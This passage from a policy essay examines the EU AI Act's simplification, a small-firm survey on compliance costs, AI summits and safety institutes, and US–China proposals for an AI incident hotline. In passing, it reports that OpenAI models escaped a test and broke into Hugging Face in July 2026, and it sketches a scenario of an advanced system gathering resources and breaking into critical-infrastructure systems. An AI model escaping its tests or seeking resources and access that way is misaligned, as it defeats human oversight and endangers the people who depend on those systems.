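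This is good evidence that the Commission had not given in to Washington on everything. It is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the Commission could have conceded on that law while enforcing others. Crum gives American pressure more weight. He writes that it combined with similar demands from European companies and politicians to make the Commission consider a pause.

The timing supports MacCarthy and Propp. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, traces the drive for simpler rules to a call by EU leaders in October 2024, before Trump won re-election. The regulation itself gives more practical reasons: standards and national authorities were late, and companies faced a heavier burden than legislators had expected.

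### The case from small firms

Graham Dufault presented the case of smaller companies to Lawfare's audience in *Graham Dufault on Small Businesses and Navigating EU AI laws* (Frazier and Dufault, 2025). Dufault is general counsel of ACT | The App Association, a trade body that represents small technology companies and campaigns for lighter rules. The episode covered a survey the association commissioned of more than 1,000 such companies.

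The polling firm TechnoMetrica surveyed companies in Europe and the United States online. ACT | The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) describes the European sample of 557 owners and senior managers of technology firms with up to 250 employees, who answered between 26 August and 7 September 2025. British firms, which work under different national rules, made up 22 percent of this sample.

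| | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms actively using AI | 50% | 62% |
| AI users that have fully integrated it into their work | 32% | 45% |
| Developers reporting launch delays due to regulation | 58% | 44% |
| Median cost reduction among firms that save money with AI | 8.9% | 10.7% |

More than a third of the European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules. Forty-three percent of all the European firms expected compliance to cost $5,000 to $25,000 or 50 to 200 staff hours a year, and another 31 percent expected more. The median developer planned to spend about $46,000 on AI in 2025, so even $5,000 to $25,000 could equal a large part of that budget.

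Other answers in the same survey were more favorable to regulation. Among European firms, 61 percent expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16 percent expected it to slow adoption. Fifty-nine percent thought additional rules would strengthen innovation, and 15 percent thought they would weaken it. Small firms may want clearer rules more than fewer rules, which would fit Benizri's complaint about overlapping laws.

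The association's publicity overstates some of the results. In the press release *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, ACT | The App Association said that 76 percent of respondents found that regulation "at least moderately" affected adoption. The survey's figure is 52 percent, and the higher number includes the 24 percent who reported only a slight effect.

A bigger problem is that the formula behind the estimated cost of delay, $109,000 to $375,000 per firm a year, omits how much firms save with AI. Most of the estimate consists of savings that firms supposedly missed while waiting for AI tools. ACT | The App Association calculated these by multiplying a typical firm's operating expenses of $1.75 million by the share of firms that save money with AI (85 percent), the share that face delays (60 percent) and two assumed adjustments (50 and 70 percent), which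 gives about $313,000 for a one-year delay. Including the survey's median saving of 8.9 percent would reduce that figure to about $28,000 and the total to roughly $38,000 to $90,000, part of which still depends on an assumed loss of revenue.

The survey also bears on the Brussels effect. Sixty percent of the European firms said they got AI tools later than firms in other regions, though most called the delay minor. The survey did not establish the cause, but if regulation caused these delays, some suppliers are holding products back from Europe instead of applying European rules everywhere.

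### Is regulation what holds European AI firms back?

The main disagreement is over whether Europe should loosen its AI rules. In September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act until people understood the risks better, according to *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025). Jones also cites the OECD, which found that European companies "are too small and constrained by regulation" to benefit from new technologies. Looser rules would address only the second of these causes.

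MacCarthy and Propp doubt that regulation is the main obstacle. They write that US technology companies often complain about the cost of rules, but ask whether those rules influence European companies' decisions to enter a market or expand. Following Bradford, they suggest that Europe's fragmented digital market, underdeveloped capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws may matter more. They also think European companies are too far behind in cloud computing and large language models for a "regulatory quick fix" to work.

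They would rather see the EU copy American industrial policy, such as subsidies, tax credits, faster permits and priority access to energy for data centres. They also suggest building on a proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which would require up to 70 percent European content in critical products. But their article does not show that these measures caused America's lead, and faster permits are a kind of deregulation. Local content rules could also hurt small European firms if extended to AI services, since 69 percent of the developers in the association's survey build on OpenAI's models.

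The survey partly supports MacCarthy and Propp. Asked about barriers, 47 percent of European developers named development and computing costs, 46 percent intellectual property, 42 percent model reliability and 38 percent unclear or restrictive regulation. On these figures, regulation is a common problem but not the leading one. The United States has no comparable federal law, yet 44 percent of American developers also reported regulatory delays, so the 14-point gap is a better starting point for judging Europe's rules than the European figure of 58 percent.

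Even that gap is weak evidence of the AI Act's effects. When the firms answered, the high-risk duties were almost a year away under the original timetable, and the duties for general-purpose models had applied for only about a month. Companies may have delayed products in anticipation, but the association's complaint also covers the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and British laws. Developers who had changed their products mentioned data handling most often, so the Commission's separate proposal to amend the GDPR, which would make it easier to use personal data to develop AI, might help them more than the changes to the AI Act. The Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) surveyed 651 entrepreneurs in June 2025, and its *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* describes them as still largely unfamiliar with the Act, so few of them can have been holding back because of its specific requirements.

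Researchers could get better evidence from what companies do. They could compare product launches, investment and relocations among European firms in high-risk fields with those of firms in other fields, and of British firms, before and after December 2027. If the high-risk group did no better during the postponement and no worse once the duties began, the Act would be an unlikely cause of Europe's lag. The researchers would have to allow for companies that rush to sell a first version before the deadline so that it stays exempt.

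## Summits, safety institutes and US–China talks

The EU can fine companies that break its AI rules, but no international body has that power. Governments have instead tried to cooperate through summits and a network of institutes that test AI models. The United States and China have also held separate talks.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit focused on the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones, and produced a declaration that both the United States and China signed. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed commitments on the safety of their frontier models, and a smaller group of governments signed a statement of intent to work together on AI safety.

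Kevin Frazier discussed the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, with three guests on *Lawfare Daily* (Frazier, Givens and colleagues, 2025). Alexandra Reeve Givens runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group. Courtney Lang is a vice president at ITI, a trade association for technology companies, and Nema Milaninia is a partner at the law firm King & Spalding. According to Frazier, 61 countries signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

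India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026. Lang welcomed this because developing countries had played a smaller part at the earlier summits. She also thought that rules acceptable to every country had become less likely, because governments were taking increasingly national approaches.

### Did Paris mark a turn from safety to security?

Frazier asked his guests whether governments were turning from AI safety to AI security. Their answers suggest that France, Britain and the United States were moving in different directions.

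France extended the programme beyond safety to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, and Lang said the hosts used the event to promote French technology companies. Britain complained that the declaration did not address national security concerns about frontier models or give enough guidance on global governance. A few days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed worries about safety as hand-wringing, according to Givens, and criticised the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR.

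The phrase "from safety to security" describes Britain best, because its government wanted the declaration to say more about the dangers of frontier models, while Vance thought governments already worried too much.

Givens objected to the new British name, which she called "political pandering". She argued that banks, hospitals and software companies need governments' help deciding what testing and transparency are appropriate, and that a focus on national security neglects this. An institute could become very good at testing whether a model helps people build weapons and still have little advice for a hospital about a diagnostic tool. But the new name was only days old, and none of the guests offered evidence that the institute had changed what it tests.

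She was more worried about the United States. Nobody from the US AI Safety Institute came to Paris, and she warned of a "scary vacuum" if the United States stopped taking part in such discussions. Milaninia expected others to step in. He noted that 45 states had considered about 600 AI bills in 2024, and he predicted that regulators would keep setting expectations through investigations and settlements. He thought this would lead to more fragmented rules, not less attention to safety. He misstated the AI Act's maximum fine as 7 percent of the profits a company makes in the EU. The Act's highest ceiling, for banned practices, is 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

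Washington has since intervened forcefully, but on security grounds. In June 2026, it used export controls to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Anthropic had reported that Mythos could find unknown software vulnerabilities. This kind of intervention does little to help the hospitals and banks that Givens had in mind.

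Givens also pointed to progress outside the declaration. The OECD launched a system for companies to report regularly on how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Critics had complained that nobody was checking whether companies complied with the code. Canada and Japan also signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

### The institutes and their network

After the first two summits, more governments set up AI safety institutes. The Seoul statement outlined how they would cooperate, and in November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. Lang said the meeting produced a joint framework for assessing risk. China was not among the initial members, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret.

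In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network has also changed its name. Christoph calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and lists the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea among its members. The British institute, the American one and the network have all dropped "safety" from their names, but the network's members, which still include the United States, continue to work on shared methods for evaluating models.

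Christoph hopes that the AI Office's new powers over model developers will help this work. He argues that regulators elsewhere can build on the results if enforcement produces "useful, portable compliance information", but that the EU will have lost credibility and gained nothing if it produces only paperwork. Influence through shared information would differ from the Brussels effect, because other countries could use what the EU learns without copying its law.

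He does not explain how the information would be shared. Developers give the AI Office confidential documents about their models, and they would probably resist sharing them with a dozen governments. Test methods are easier to share. If the office develops a reliable test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, the British institute could run it using its own access to the model.

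### Ruhl's proposal for an AI hotline

The network does not include China, so it cannot help much if an AI accident causes a crisis between Washington and Beijing. Christian Ruhl proposed a remedy in the Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). Ruhl manages the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, and discloses that the fund paid for one of the studies he cites in support of such measures.

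Ruhl takes his models from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegraph, and the ambassador had to trust the messenger to go straight to the telegraph office. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 and used it in later crises, including the Six Day War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents over the hotline and to give warning of planned missile launches.

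He describes two situations in which an AI hotline might help:

- An American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the machine is doing is unintended.
- China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a very advanced system, which has begun to accumulate resources on stock markets and is trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing may have only minutes to act together.

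The first situation is harder for a hotline to resolve, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack might also call it a malfunction. In the second, both countries are potential victims, so they have a reason to believe each other. The second situation has also become easier to imagine since July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. But a call would help only if the people on the line understood the system or could quickly reach someone who did.

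Ruhl writes that Washington and Beijing could agree to discuss AI incidents on the hotline they have had since 1998, or on the Defense Telephone Link their militaries have had since 2008, instead of setting up a new line. He admits that it is hard to tell how well hotlines work, since most calls are classified. His best example involving China is from 2020, when American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart.

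The next step would be an agreement like the one from 1971. Each country could notify the other before a major training run or before deploying a new AI-enabled military system. Ruhl compares this with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to notify the US government of such training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the US government would need another way to learn about training runs before it could tell China about them.

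Ruhl himself raises the most serious objection, which is that China has ignored hotlines during crises. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in a September 2026 article for ChinaTalk that when the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the call. Ruhl sees China's record as a reason to work harder on a shared habit of using hotlines. He may be right, but that record is not evidence that China would answer a new one.

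### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Ruhl wrote three weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts under two senior officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China wanted the United States to lift export controls on chips, and the meeting produced no meaningful progress.

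AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* gives a more favorable account of the Geneva talks. It credits them with Biden and Xi Jinping's statement later in 2024 affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement, and that each country already had its own reasons for the policy. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

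Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. The first dialogue took place about four months after the Beijing meeting, during trade consultations in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent used the dialogue to propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and that the two sides did not discuss chip controls.

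Days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). So the central part of Ruhl's proposal became official policy just over two years after he published it, though neither government has announced any duty to give notice of training runs.

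In the autumn, it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments promised to hold another round of the dialogue in November. By 17 November, they had not announced a date or said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

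Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The report doesn't mention a separate round of the AI dialogue. The scope of the agreement is also unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. If only major operations count, the agreement might not cover a small autonomous weapon on patrol, like the one at the start of Ruhl's first scenario.

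### How much should the two governments try to agree on?

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report by Godek and Elmgren for the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues for a permanent body. The body would define AI risks and incidents in common terms, share information routinely, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

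MacCarthy and Schonander propose more modest talks, in which officials with technical expertise would regularly tell each other how they test models and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander think even the agreed "red lines" that the analyst Paul Triolo has suggested go too far for now. They would keep chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and oppose using the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models.

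The two proposals overlap more than they seem to. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that each side might promise to contact the other about urgent developments between meetings. But that promise would be of little use unless both governments agreed on what counts as urgent, which would require at least some of the shared definitions that Godek and Elmgren recommend. Without them, one government might treat a strange failure in its power grid as an attack while the other was still deciding whether to report its own model's behaviour.

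*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street shortly before the May summit, warns against formal limits on AI. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until Japan withdrew and built as it liked, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly broke. Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on battleships, because outsiders cannot tell whether a research programme obeys a treaty.

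This is a strong argument against a treaty limiting what each country may build. It also counts against Ruhl's idea that countries notify each other of training runs, since a country that reported honestly would reveal its plans to one that did not. It is much weaker against a hotline, which limits nobody's research. R Street accepts this and praises the Cold War hotline, but its advice not to sign anything is too broad, because Washington and Moscow set up that hotline by signing an agreement.

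### Can a channel work without trust?

All these writers accept some form of crisis communication. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether two governments that distrust each other would use a channel in a crisis. The two sides don't need to trust each other's intentions in general for a channel to work, but someone has to answer, and the warning has to be believable enough to affect what the other side does next.

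The historical record is mixed. Milley's reported call in 2020 went through when China feared an attack, but Austin's call in 2023 did not go through. Kimmel adds that China suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. An AI channel could fail the same way over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for the talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six worked on unofficial dialogues about AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The sample is tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts.

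Some Chinese experts also want a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for one in May 2026, warning that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging incident reports but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. AI Safety China, which summarises both views, notes that they are not official policy.

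Bessent has given Cai some reason for concern. In May he said the talks would not be happening if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If Chinese officials conclude the dialogue is a way to hold their companies back, they may attend the meetings and share little.

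The channel's first uses could therefore matter more than its founding documents. A government could start by reporting a minor incident that embarrasses nobody, or by making a scheduled test call, so that staff on both sides learn whom to ask and how quickly to expect an answer. These exchanges would take little effort, and if they repeatedly went unanswered, both governments would know not to rely on the line in a crisis.
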